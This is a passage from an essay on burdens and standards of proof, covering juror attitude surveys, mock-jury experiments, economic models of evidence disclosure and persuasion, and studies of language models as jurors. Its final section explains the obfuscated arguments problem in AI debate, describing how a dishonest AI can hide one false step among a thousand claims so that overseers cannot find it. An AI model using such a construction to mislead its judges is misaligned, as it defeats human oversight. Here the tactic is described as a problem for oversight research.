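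Across seven studies, Garrett and Mitchell asked more than 12,000 Americans whether convicting the innocent or failing to convict the guilty does more harm to society. Sixty-one percent considered the two errors equally bad, 25 percent thought convicting the innocent was worse, and 14 percent thought failing to convict the guilty was worse. In a separate version with five possible answers, 63 percent considered the errors equally bad. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents gave that answer.

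Older surveys seemed to show the opposite. The General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, asks which error is worse without offering "equally bad" as an answer, and about 74 percent of those who choose say convicting the innocent. *Citizen attitudes toward errors in criminal justice* (Xiong, Greenleaf and Goldschmidt, 2017) showed that leaving out the undecided inflates such figures. In a 2006 British survey, 64 percent of the people who picked an error said convicting the innocent was worse, but they were only 51 percent of everyone asked. In a 2005 Chinese survey, respondents were almost evenly split, at 44 and 42 percent.

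However, undecided people cannot explain the whole American difference, because by Xiong and colleagues' count only 3.4 percent of Americans in the 2006 survey said they could not choose. Many people who call the errors equally bad would apparently side with Blackstone if pressed. Garrett and Mitchell also asked people to divide 100 mistaken verdicts between wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. The most common answer was 50 of each, but the average was 39 wrongful convictions and 61 wrongful acquittals. People were also willing to pay, on average, about $69 a year more in tax to reduce wrongful convictions than to reduce wrongful acquittals. The public does seem to lean towards protecting the innocent, but by much less than ten to one.

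These attitudes correlate with verdicts. In one study of forensic evidence, 58 percent of the mock jurors who most wanted to avoid wrongful acquittals voted to convict, compared with 25 percent of those who most wanted to avoid wrongful convictions, though both groups saw the same evidence. Both groups were minorities, so the gap overstates how much two typical jurors would differ. It also doesn't prove that the attitude causes the verdict, because someone who believes that the police rarely arrest the wrong person has a reason both to worry less about wrongful convictions and to convict more often.

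Garrett and Mitchell found that jurors who reject Blackstone's view are also more receptive to the prosecution's evidence, so the gap may not come only from the different thresholds that Kaplan's formula would point to. This makes the problem harder to fix. A clearer instruction might raise a juror's threshold from 70 to 90 percent, but that would do little for a defendant if the juror already thinks a shaky fingerprint match makes guilt 95 percent likely. Garrett and Mitchell therefore recommend stricter screening of cases before trial and tighter limits on prosecution evidence, neither of which depends on jurors following instructions.

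Standard jury instructions do not mention the law's preference for wrongful acquittals over wrongful convictions, and jurors might behave differently if told about it. Garrett, Mitchell and two colleagues tested this with a nationally representative sample for an article forthcoming in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*. Participants read about a burglary trial in which the defence lawyer either made an ordinary argument or reminded the jury of Blackstone's maxim. According to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*, the reminder has so far not weakened the link between people's attitudes and their willingness to convict. Jurors may discount a principle they hear from the defendant's own lawyer, so the same words from a judge might still have an effect.

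### Changing the words

In the mid-1970s, Kerr and colleagues gave each of 645 students one of three versions of the criminal standard. One treated almost any doubt as reasonable, another required a substantial doubt, and the third left "reasonable doubt" undefined. Students who heard the first version were the least likely to convict, so wording can matter, at least when it changes what counts as a reasonable doubt.

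The legal system relies on jurors understanding "preponderance of the evidence" and "beyond a reasonable doubt" as different amounts of proof. Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton tested this in 1985 with mock civil cases. When they defined the standards in the usual legal language, stricter standards did not reduce the number of verdicts for the plaintiff. When they expressed the standards as probabilities of 51, 71 and 91 percent, verdicts for the plaintiff fell as the required probability rose. Kagehiro's 1990 review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, reports the same pattern and adds that combining a legal definition with a number also worked.

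The legal phrases had mixed effects in other experiments. In MacCoun's car theft case, mock jurors convicted more often under the preponderance standard than under reasonable doubt. But 223 jurors who read a summary of an arson case found arson about equally often under the two standards.

The strength of the cases may be part of the explanation. A juror who thinks the defendant is 97 percent likely to be guilty will convict under either standard, and one who thinks he is 30 percent likely will acquit under either. The choice of standard affects only jurors whose estimates fall between the two thresholds, so an experiment needs many of them to detect an effect. MacCoun's case was close. But case strength cannot explain Kagehiro and Stanton's results, because stating the standard as a number changed verdicts when stating it in words did not.

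Stating a standard numerically does not guarantee that people will apply it correctly either. *Mock jurors made mistakes assigning liability* (Lariviere, 2015) reports that people given a clear civil standard and precise evidence still assigned liability wrongly. In a study of 704 people who read about an armed robbery, a numerical instruction did not make them understand or apply reasonable doubt more consistently than the ordinary instruction did.

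Judges have mostly resisted numbers. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, wrote in 1988 that numerical probabilities help investors, gamblers and scientists but are unlikely to help jurors. Kagehiro and Stanton's results are evidence against this. But a judge who told jurors to convict at 91 percent would also be publicly telling them that some of the people they convict may be innocent. That would conflict with Brennan's hope that the criminal standard preserves confidence in the courts.

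An added instruction can also weaken the standard of proof. Some American judges define reasonable doubt and then tell jurors to search for the truth. The defence lawyer Michael Cicchini and the psychologist Lawrence White found that mock jurors who heard this addition convicted at almost twice the rate of those who heard only the reasonable doubt instruction. A juror searching for the truth may choose the more believable story, which is close to the civil standard. Judges can easily avoid this problem by leaving out the added instruction.

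### What happens in the jury room

Most of these experiments recorded the verdicts of individuals, but real jurors have to agree with one another. In many mock-jury studies, a faction that favours acquittal wins more often than an equally large faction that favours conviction, so a group that starts out evenly divided is more likely to acquit than to convict.

Groups in MacCoun's 1984 experiment leaned towards acquittal, but the results did not support the idea that the reasonable doubt standard was responsible. The standard is a natural explanation because a juror arguing for acquittal needs only to raise one doubt that the others accept as reasonable, while a juror arguing for conviction has to remove every such doubt. That advantage should disappear under the preponderance standard, but MacCoun did not find that it did.

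He and Kerr tried again in a 1988 paper and got the result that the explanation predicts. Groups favoured acquittal under reasonable doubt, but neither faction had an advantage under preponderance. The 1988 result is the better known, and it suggests that a standard can affect a verdict by giving one side a stronger argument, even if it has little effect on jurors' views before they deliberate. But with one experiment for the explanation and one against it, the explanation is little more than plausible.

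Deliberation can also introduce new errors. MacCoun gave his mock jurors photographs of the defendant that varied in attractiveness. The defendant's looks made no detectable difference to jurors' verdicts before deliberation, but afterwards groups were significantly less likely to convict him if he was handsome. A lean towards acquittal protects innocent people only if it depends on the evidence, and here it depended partly on the defendant's looks.

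### Changes of rule outside the laboratory

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison, so it is useful to look at a real legal system that changed its standard, as England and Wales did for suicide. Coroners there, sometimes with a jury, investigate sudden and unexplained deaths. For a long time they could record a suicide only if the evidence met the criminal standard, a rule that dated from when suicide was a crime.

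In 2016 James Maughan, a prisoner, was found hanged in his cell. The coroner thought the evidence too weak for a jury to be sure that Maughan had meant to die, so he asked the jurors what had probably happened. They answered that Maughan had probably intended to kill himself. His brother challenged the finding, and in July 2018 the High Court ruled that the civil standard applies to findings of suicide. The UK Supreme Court agreed in November 2020, by three to two, and extended the standard to findings of unlawful killing.

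Maughan's inquest is a rare case in which the same evidence failed one standard and met the other. The national figures are less clear. Registered suicides in England and Wales rose after the ruling, but the Office for National Statistics found that the rise had begun earlier and that the ruling had not significantly changed the suicide rate. That rate is a poor test of whether coroners followed the ruling, because the official definition of suicide already includes most deaths from injury or poisoning where the intent is undetermined. If a coroner records a suicide where he would once have left the question open, the total stays the same. A better test would compare coroners' conclusions in similar deaths before and after July 2018.

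Scotland changed the verdicts available to juries but kept its standard of proof. For centuries, Scottish juries could choose between guilty, not guilty and not proven, and the last two had the same legal effect. In a study the Scottish Government published in 2019, researchers showed filmed trials to 64 mock juries and varied the number of verdicts, the size of the jury and the majority required. Jurors were less likely to favour conviction when not proven was available, and they disagreed about what it meant. The standard of proof was the same throughout, so having a second acquittal verdict made some jurors more reluctant to convict.

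The Scottish Parliament voted in September 2025 to abolish the not proven verdict. Judging by the mock juries, this change alone would probably lead to more convictions. But the same legislation raised the majority needed to convict from eight of the fifteen jurors to ten, which should lead to fewer. If the conviction rate changes, it will be hard to tell which reform caused it.

### Language models in the jury box

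Researchers have begun to put language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in the place of jurors and judges. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeated a mock-jury experiment about a sexual assault, using 2,304 responses from three 2024 models (GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) instead of people. The models rated guilt as more likely than the humans did, at about 64 percent on average compared with 59 percent, but they convicted less often, in 21 percent of cases compared with 49 percent.

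Sun and colleagues concluded that the models required more proof than the humans did. Simon's method can roughly estimate how much more. If the models convicted in the 21 percent of cases where they rated guilt highest, and their ratings roughly followed a bell curve, their threshold was about 74 percent. The same calculation puts the humans' threshold at about 59 percent. Both are well below the 90 percent that judges name.

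Other results also suggest that chatbots are cautious jurors. The UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* describes a case in which ChatGPT first leaned towards convicting a teenager of helping in a robbery. After discussion, it joined Claude and Grok in acquitting him for lack of evidence. One trial is only an anecdote, but all three models at least discussed the burden of proof correctly.

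Systems built to predict court judgments have the opposite tendency. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) finds that they lean strongly towards guilty verdicts, and attributes this to their training on facts as prosecutors stated them. So whether AI favours the accused depends on what the developers trained the system to do and whose account of the facts it receives.

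A low conviction rate also doesn't show that a model is following the standard. The model might avoid harsh answers for some other reason, and would then find against defendants just as rarely under the civil standard. To test this, researchers would have to give models the same cases under different standards and compare the verdicts, as Kagehiro and Stanton did with people. None of the studies described here does that. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) collected 432,000 decisions from 20 models, but varied the defendants, their statements and the jurors' invented backgrounds, not the standard. The politics Wu assigned to a juror strongly affected the severity of the verdict, even though the instructions were the same.

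Models seem good at following other legal rules. In *Judge AI*, GPT-4o decided an invented appeal that earlier researchers had given to human judges. It followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges gave less weight to precedent. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) extended the work to a newer model and a dispute about which state's law governs a car accident, and found no logical errors in the model's legal reasoning. But choosing the right law is a different skill from deciding whether the evidence is strong enough. In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) list the burden of proof among the problems an AI judge would still have to solve, and warn that a system could decide a case on weak evidence without applying the burden.

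*PROSE* (2026) comes closest to testing whether models can judge if proof is sufficient. It presents the facts of criminal cases in four versions: one keeps everything, one drops only inessential details, one withholds the decisive support for the charge, and one leaves just the accusation. A good fact-finder should convict on the first two and acquit on the last two. The second version controls for length, because a model that acquitted whenever the description was short would get it wrong. The test shows whether a model notices that proof is missing, but it uses a single threshold for sufficient proof, so it cannot show whether a model would change its threshold when told to.

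Outside the law, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested something closer to a movable threshold. Researchers told GPT-4o to decline any question on which its confidence was below a stated level. The number of questions it declined changed with the level, and its confidence measured beforehand still helped predict which ones. Similarly, Kagehiro and Stanton found that stating the standard as a number can change verdicts. But the threshold instruction also influenced GPT-4o's confidence when the researchers measured it under that instruction. Anyone who wants a model to estimate the probability of guilt without being influenced by the standard should probably ask for the estimate before mentioning the standard.

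Models do worse when they have to work out the threshold from the stakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses s points and declining earns nothing. The best policy is to answer only if the probability of being right is above s/(s + 1), as in Kaplan's formula. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for errors until models should have declined most questions, but they still answered almost all of them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found better results when models chose whether to accept contracts they might fail to complete. Their choices came fairly close to maximising expected utility, given their own estimates of success. These results suggest that someone who wants a model to apply a 91 percent threshold should state the number rather than expect the model to infer it from a remark that wrongful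 convictions are terrible, though nobody has shown that stating it would work for verdicts.

A burden of persuasion also requires a fact-finder to recognise when the evidence leaves a question open. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined AI judges that could return a verdict for neither side and found that they did so too rarely. In one condition, the judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. When they wrongly gave a one-sided verdict, most of the judges had usually listed evidence on both sides. Two judges with publicly available weights had done so in fewer than half of such cases (27 of 58 and 13 of 37).

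Groups of models can have the opposite problem. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) had models re-enact the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades eleven others to acquit. The most common result was a hung jury, because the other jurors did not change their votes, and only one model, Llama 4 Scout, reached a verdict. A hung jury doesn't acquit anybody, so the lean towards acquittal that MacCoun and Kerr found in human groups could not appear.

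Individual models are easier to persuade when the advocates are skilled. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested 20 models or model versions as judges between AI advocates of differing ability. The stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 percent of cases on average, and 90 percent in the most lopsided contests, according to Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*. Even a judge that applied a 91 percent threshold perfectly would make many mistakes if a good advocate could raise its estimate of the probability of guilt from 60 to 95 percent.

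## Who should have to produce the evidence?

A fact-finder can apply a standard of proof only to the evidence it sees, and in an adversarial system the parties decide what to show. The burden of production influences that decision because it determines which side loses if neither produces evidence. According to economists, who should carry the burden depends mostly on what the parties know and what evidence costs.

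How convinced a court must be and who must produce the evidence are separate choices. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, imagine a lawsuit in which both sides have the same videotape and nobody disputes that it is genuine. Suppose everyone expects the court to rule for the plaintiff if neither side plays the tape. A defendant whom the tape cleared would play it, so if he doesn't, the court can conclude that he was at fault. It could reach that conclusion whether the standard of proof was 1 percent or 99 percent certainty.

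### Who pays for the proof?

In Hay and Spier's model, both sides know what the evidence shows, the court sees all of it or none of it, and presenting it costs less than losing. If the plaintiff has the burden, she presents the evidence when it supports her and otherwise gives up. The defendant never presents anything, because he wins anyway if the evidence doesn't support her and can't win if it does. If the defendant has the burden, he presents the evidence when it clears him, and the plaintiff stays silent. The right side wins under both rules, so the burden determines only who pays to present evidence and how often.

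The side with the burden pays to produce evidence only when it is right. The expected cost of giving the plaintiff the burden is therefore the probability that she is right multiplied by her cost of proof. The same calculation gives the expected cost for the defendant, and the court should give the burden to whichever side has the lower expected cost.

In Hay and Spier's illustration, people take proper care 90 percent of the time and proof costs the plaintiff 50 percent more than it costs the defendant. Suppose that surgeons perform 1,000 operations, 100 of them carelessly, and that proof costs a patient $1,500 and a surgeon $1,000. The operation fails in 40 of the careless cases and 180 of the careful ones. Surgeons leave an instrument inside the patient in 20 of the careless cases and one of the careful ones. Every patient with a bad result sues.

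| What the court knows | Careless surgeons | Careful surgeons | Total cost if patients have the burden | Total cost if surgeons have the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operation failed | 40 | 180 | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| The surgeon left an instrument inside | 20 | 1 | $30,000 | $1,000 |

When an operation fails, the patients should have to produce the evidence, even though theirs costs more, because otherwise 180 careful surgeons would have to prove that they did nothing wrong. When an instrument is left inside a patient, the surgeon should have to produce it. With these costs and this level of care, the burden should move to the surgeon only when the bad result is more than six times as common after careless operations as after careful ones.

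Courts similarly require a defendant to produce evidence of his care after an accident that usually results from negligence, such as a surgical instrument left inside a patient. This doctrine is called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Other exceptions exist because one side can prove the point more easily. A debtor who says he has paid must prove it because he can show a receipt, while the creditor would have to prove that no payment ever came. Taxpayers who dispute a bill in the American tax court generally have the burden of proof because they have the records. Courts also presume that a letter reached its address, because this is nearly always true and proving it each time would waste money.

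The same arithmetic supports leaving the evidence to the parties. A court that investigated for itself would not know in advance what it would find, so it would have to look into all 220 failed operations. If patients had the burden of proof, they would gather evidence in only 40. The court's inquiries would be cheaper in total only if each cost less than about $270.

The 180 patients of careful surgeons have no reason to sue, though, if they know that their surgeons were careful. Hay argues in *Allocating the Burden of Proof* that if both sides know the truth and every dispute goes to court, only patients with good claims will sue, whoever has the burden. Making them prove those claims wastes $60,000. If surgeons had the burden instead, the 40 careless ones would produce no evidence and lose, so nobody would spend anything. The usual rule, which puts the burden on the plaintiff, therefore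 seems to be backwards.

Hay finds two reasons why putting the burden on the plaintiff may be right after all. A patient may not know whether her surgeon was careless, so she may sue in good faith on a bad claim. The chance of an out-of-court settlement also gives people a reason to bring claims they know to be worthless. A surgeon who would have to spend $1,000 proving his care will pay something less than that to settle. If the patient has the burden, her threat to sue is empty and he can ignore it. The drawbacks of putting the burden on a party grow as its evidence gets more expensive, as it is more often in the right, as it has more at stake, and as a mistake against it does more social harm.

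The side with the burden also usually presents first, which can be a disadvantage. *The First and Last Word in Debates* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2017) analyzes debates in which the side that goes first loses if it presents nothing, and the other side can choose its witnesses after seeing the first side's. In this setting, neither side would ever prefer to go first if both have the same evidence, but going first can sometimes help if their evidence differs, because it can stop an opponent from showing that it had the same witness available.

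### What should a judge make of silence?

The videotape example works because the court knows the defendant has the tape. Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that a sufficiently suspicious judge can use the same reasoning to make a party reveal everything it knows, even when the evidence is a matter of degree.

Suppose a factory has spilled 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 tonnes of waste into a river, with each amount equally likely, and has records of the exact amount. It cannot forge the records, but it can withhold them. The court will set damages according to its best estimate of the spill. If every such factory stayed silent, the estimate would be 2 tonnes, so factories that spilled 0 or 1 would do better to show their records. Silence would then mean 2, 3 or 4 tonnes, an average of 3, so factories that spilled 2 would disclose as well. The average among the silent would rise to 3.5, and those that spilled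 3 would also disclose. Only factories that spilled 4 tonnes would have nothing to gain from disclosure, so the court could assume that any silent factory spilled 4. Economists call this unravelling.

The judge has to be clever enough to read silence this way, but Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), found that competition between the parties can make up for a judge who isn't. If a fisherman downstream has the same records as the factory, he will show them whenever the judge's estimate is too low, and the factory will show them whenever the estimate is too high. The judge then learns the truth without drawing any inferences from silence. This requires the two sides to have sufficiently opposed interests, and in some other settings the judge needs both competing parties and scepticism.

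Scepticism works much less well if the judge cannot tell whether a silent party has any evidence. Steven Shavell and Hyun Song Shin showed that parties may then succeed in hiding facts that would hurt them. Suppose that 50 out of 100 factories have lost their records and spilled 2 tonnes on average, and that another 20 have records showing 3 or 4 tonnes. If these 70 stay silent, the court's best estimate for each is about 2.4 tonnes. Factories with records of 0, 1 or 2 tonnes will therefore disclose them, while those with records of 3 or 4 will stay silent. As a result, a factory that spilled 4 tonnes pays for only 2.4, as does a factory that spilled nothing but lost its records.

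The court could treat every silent factory as though it had spilled 4 tonnes. This would draw out all existing records, but also make the 50 factories without records pay, on average, for twice what they spilled. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many such factories there are and whether they could have kept better records.

So a judge needs to know how likely each side is to have evidence. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) derives a rule for an arbitrator that takes this into account and shows how the rule should change as the parties become better or worse informed. For example, suppose the plaintiff is right in 50 of 100 disputes and the defendant in the other 50. A plaintiff who is right has proof 80 percent of the time, but a defendant who is right has it only 20 percent of the time. Nobody will bring proof in 50 of the disputes, 10 in which the plaintiff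 is right and 40 in which the defendant is. The court will therefore make 10 mistakes if plaintiffs have the burden and 40 if defendants have it.

The well-informed side should therefore have the burden here, because its failure to produce evidence is more informative. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) uses this idea to compare arbitrators who listen to the parties with arbitrators who investigate. Listening is strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. In the example, an investigator who found proof in a random half of all disputes would also have 50 inconclusive cases, but the plaintiff would be right in half of them, so he could only guess and would make 25 mistakes instead of 10. The arbitrator who listens does better because a well-informed plaintiff's failure to bring proof suggests that she is wrong,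 whereas an investigator's failure to find it reveals nothing about who is right.

This reasoning could threaten the presumption of innocence, since an accused person often knows more than anyone about what he did. Suppose that half of all defendants are guilty, that the innocent can prove their innocence 80 percent of the time, and that prosecutors can prove guilt 60 percent of the time. For every 100 defendants, putting the burden on the prosecution causes 20 wrongful acquittals, and putting it on the accused causes 10 wrongful convictions. Moving the burden to the accused would halve the number of mistakes, but anyone who thinks a wrongful conviction is more than twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal should still leave it with the prosecution.

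In *Disclosure of evidence and resolution of disputes* (2009), Joel Sobel studied disputes in which each side knows how strong its own claim is but proof is expensive. Each side can withhold evidence but cannot distort it. He found that there are typically two kinds of equilibrium, meaning patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by acting differently. In one, each side has some chance of winning without presenting proof. In the other, one particular side wins only if it proves its claim. A rule about the burden of proof therefore works partly by setting everyone's expectations about which pattern will occur. Sobel's comparison of how well different rules served society gave ambiguous results, so a court cannot assume that placing the burden on one side is always better than leaving the matter open.

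### When evidence costs one side more

In all these examples, the evidence already exists. *The War of Information* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006) models a trial in which two advocates must pay to generate it. Neither knows at the start who is right. At any moment, only the side that would lose if the trial ended there has a reason to pay for more evidence. Eventually one side falls so far behind that it gives up.

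The side with cheaper evidence keeps producing it for longer before giving up. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and rules for whichever side is more likely to be right. Suppose also that the side with cheaper evidence gives up only when the judge thinks it has a 10 percent chance of being right, while the other side gives up once the judge puts that chance at 60 percent. The side with cheaper evidence will then win 80 percent of cases, because the judge's final beliefs must average the 50 percent she started with. In 100 cases, it wins 32 that it should have lost, and the other side wins 2 that it should have lost. If each side held out until the judge was 80 percent sure that it was wrong, each would win half the time and there would be 20 errors instead of 34.

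Gul and Pesendorfer show that the judge can improve accuracy by setting a threshold above 50 percent for the side with cheaper evidence. That side then starts behind, so it has to pay for more of the evidence. At the best threshold, the side with more expensive evidence wins more often than its opponent, even though both are equally likely to be right.

That would be a reason for a strict criminal standard even if wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals were equally bad. A prosecutor can call on police officers and forensic laboratories, while many defendants depend on an overworked public defender. In the model, however, the judge understands all the evidence, and more of it always helps her. She also knows which side has the higher costs, which in practice is easy to guess in a criminal trial but harder in a dispute between two companies.

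### The prosecutor who designs the investigation

A party with the burden of proof may also decide what evidence exists. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He doesn't know who is guilty, but he chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question. The law requires him to report the full results. The judge knows his motives and how he designed the investigation, and she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 percent.

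Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is only 30 percent likely to be guilty. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions by designing an imperfect investigation that gives a result of "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each defendant with that result is 50 percent likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, including the 30 who are innocent. She knows that most defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation this way, but convicting is still a reasonable response to each "guilty" result.

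A prosecutor who designs the investigation to win as many convictions as possible would let no guilty person go free. If the investigation cleared a guilty defendant, the prosecutor could change it to return a "guilty" result for him instead. That would add one conviction and make a "guilty" result more convincing, so the investigation could also return that result for an innocent person and still be convincing enough to convict.

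At a threshold of t, the same reasoning lets the prosecutor add (1 − t)/t innocent people for each guilty one.

| Threshold | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 79% | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| 91% (10/11) | 33 | 3 | 0 |
| 99% | 30.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The 79 percent row comes from *Wrongful Conviction, Persuasion and Loss Aversion* (Robertson, 2018), which uses experiments on people's dislike of losses to estimate how heavily a judge might weigh a wrongful conviction. At a threshold of 10/11, one in eleven people convicted is innocent. The prosecutor still gets more than 30 convictions however strict the judge is, unless the judge demands certainty.

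Here a higher threshold spares 27 innocent people without freeing any guilty ones, because the prosecutor responds to a stricter judge by investigating better. The stricter standard therefore improves discrimination between the guilty and the innocent. In the bell-curve courts, the evidence was fixed, so a higher threshold could spare innocent people only by freeing guilty ones.

The result also shows a weakness in Kaplan's formula. According to the formula, a judge who considers the two errors equally bad should convict at 50 percent. She then makes 30 errors, all of them wrongful convictions. She would also have made 30 errors by acquitting everyone without looking at any evidence, so the investigation did not reduce her errors. If she committed to a 10/11 threshold instead, she would make only 3. Demanding more proof than the harms alone would justify can therefore reduce errors, as long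 as the other side can supply it and believes that she won't relent.

The prosecutor's success depends on several assumptions, and Kamenica and Gentzkow discuss how realistic they are. One assumption, that he must report his results, has some basis in law. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused. But his success also depends on controlling what evidence comes to light. If an unexpected witness clears someone, he has to report that too, and his design no longer works as planned.

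The cost of investigating makes a larger difference. In *Costly Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2013), the same prosecutor pays more for investigations that remove more uncertainty. With moderate costs and a 50 percent threshold, the judge convicts 43 of the 100 defendants, about half of them innocent. About 8 of the 30 guilty defendants go free because the prosecutor can no longer afford an investigation that clears only innocent people. With very high costs, he doesn't investigate and everyone goes free.

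A stricter threshold can then let more guilty defendants go free. If we keep Gentzkow and Kamenica's moderate costs but raise the threshold to 10/11, their cost formula implies that no investigation that could meet it would be worth its cost. The prosecutor therefore doesn't investigate, and all 30 guilty defendants go free instead of 8.

Good evidence may also be impossible to obtain. Suppose the best possible investigation makes the case look strong for 60 percent of guilty defendants and 5 percent of innocent ones, as ordinary evidence did in the example with weak, middling and strong cases. With 30 guilty and 70 innocent defendants, 18 guilty people and 3.5 innocent ones would have strong-looking cases. Each would be about 84 percent likely to be guilty, so a judge with a 10/11 threshold would have to acquit them all. The justices in *Addington* worried that psychiatric evidence had this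 kind of limit, which a prosecutor's ingenuity cannot overcome.

The prosecutor also has to know how strict the judge is. If he designs an investigation for a 50 percent threshold and she requires 79 percent, she acquits all 60 people he hoped to convict. Robertson points out that persuasion fails completely if the prosecutor underestimates the threshold, but he loses only some convictions if he overestimates it. An uncertain prosecutor therefore has a reason to investigate more thoroughly than he thinks he needs to.

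The prosecutor also needs to know the base rate, the share of defendants who are guilty. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40 percent of defendants. If the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50 percent likely, the base rate could be anywhere from 20 percent to nearly 70 percent. It is 20 percent if half of the people she convicts are innocent and so is everyone she acquits. It is nearly 70 percent if everyone she convicts is guilty and each person she acquits is almost 50 percent likely to be guilty. A prosecutor who overestimates the base rate will try to convict too many innocent people and lose every case.

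Finally, the judge has to be able to see how the prosecutor investigated. If she can't, and she trusts a "guilty" result, he can secretly make the test even less demanding. Escudé (2026), in *Covert learning and disclosure*, finds that when someone gathers information in secret, the listener has to assume the worst that is consistent with what she hears. This can help the judge if conclusive proof of guilt is the only claim she can check. She will ignore anything less, so the prosecutor's best choice is to find out exactly who is guilty and prove it, and she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and nobody else. But in this model gathering information is free and conclusive proof is always available, so the result has the same weakness as the original one.

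### Burdens that reward care

*Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2007) combines several of these problems in a model of medical negligence. The court in the model wants to give doctors the strongest reason to be careful. As in the economists' argument about theft, this means minimizing the sum of the two error rates. The court should therefore hold the doctor liable whenever the evidence is more likely to appear after carelessness than after care. This is a preponderance standard if the court starts at even odds and ignores the doctor's reputation and statistics about doctors in general.

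This is a new reason to rule for John in the rodeo case. If attendance figures were enough to hold a spectator liable, he would lose whether or not he had bought a ticket, so the threat of a lawsuit would give him no reason to buy one.

When the parties can hide evidence, the standard stays the same, but a party's silence also counts as evidence. In Demougin and Fluet's example, both sides have a basic file, and each may also have a second one. One possible basic file is about 0.9 times as likely after carelessness as after care, so on its own it slightly favours the doctor. If the doctor has the second file 80 percent of the time and the patient has it 60 percent of the time, the ratio rises to about 1.2 when neither side produces it. The doctor then loses unless he produces something in his favour. If the patient has better access instead, the ratio falls to about 0.65, and she has to produce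 the second file to win. The burden usually falls on the better-informed party, unless the basic file points strongly the other way.

A court can apply the right standard of proof and still get stuck with the wrong burden. Suppose patients usually have only limited evidence and doctors have much more. If everyone expects a doctor to lose unless he answers the patient's evidence, careful doctors will answer it, and the court can fairly hold silence against the others. But if everyone expects the patient to lose, even a careful doctor has no reason to spend money on a reply. The court then can't infer carelessness from his silence, so it rules for him, and patients stop suing. Both situations are stable, as in Sobel's model, but the first gives doctors a stronger reason to take care.

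Legislators or higher courts can fix this by telling judges where the burden lies. But their rules have to cover many different cases and will sometimes be wrong. Demougin and Fluet suggest a more active judge, who looks at the basic file and announces how she will rule if nobody adds anything. The side that would lose then knows it needs to speak. They show that this approach always leads to the better outcome in their model. It is closer to the practice in civil-law countries, where judges themselves question the parties.

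On these models, the better-informed side should usually have the burden of production when:

- the judge has good reason to think that it has the evidence or could get it at reasonable cost;
- it can produce the evidence more cheaply than the other side could;
- the judge can check what it produces and see how it gathered the evidence, which rules out arguments too long to check;
- it is not in the right so often that it would spend most of its time proving the obvious;
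- a mistake against it does not do so much more harm that the other side should bear the risk instead.

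## Should an AI's claim be rejected unless it is proved?

An AI that claims to have the right answer usually knows more than its judge and can produce evidence more easily. In the economists' models, these are reasons to put the burden of proof on the AI. But those models assume that the judge can check the evidence, and a capable AI can produce an argument far too long for anyone to check. If the judge is still unsure at the end, the rules of the oversight game have to determine who loses.

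Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, describe how such a rule works in two stages. The fact-finder first sorts the arguments into accepted, rejected and undecided, then rejects any undecided argument made by the side with the burden of persuasion. In two of their examples, the court is equally unsure but the burden falls on different sides. In the first, a woman has intentionally shot a robber in her house, and the evidence conflicts on whether he was threatening her with a gun or running away. The prosecution has to disprove self-defence, so the court acquits her. In the second, a patient has suffered harm and nobody can establish whether the doctor followed the medical guidelines. The doctor has to prove that she was not negligent, so she loses.

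### Arguments too long to search

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The paper calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A dishonest debater can use logic to build an argument whose false step is hard to find. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement A whose truth is hard to determine, and argues that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these steps is false, but the opponent can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can split each step again in the same way, which gives four statements with one falsehood among them, then eight. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and only one is false.

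If the opposing AI, the critic, has to point to the false statement, a random guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so the dishonest claimant nearly always wins. Letting the critic win just by saying that there must be an error somewhere would make honest claimants lose too, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a true argument with 1,024 steps.

As Barnes and Christiano pointed out, the judge sees almost the same thing whether the argument is sound or flawed. The argument is long, one side thinks it is probably sound, the other thinks it is probably flawed, and nearly every step that anyone checks turns out to be right. Because the judge can't tell a sound argument from a flawed one, moving the burden of proof from one side to the other replaces false acceptances with false rejections.

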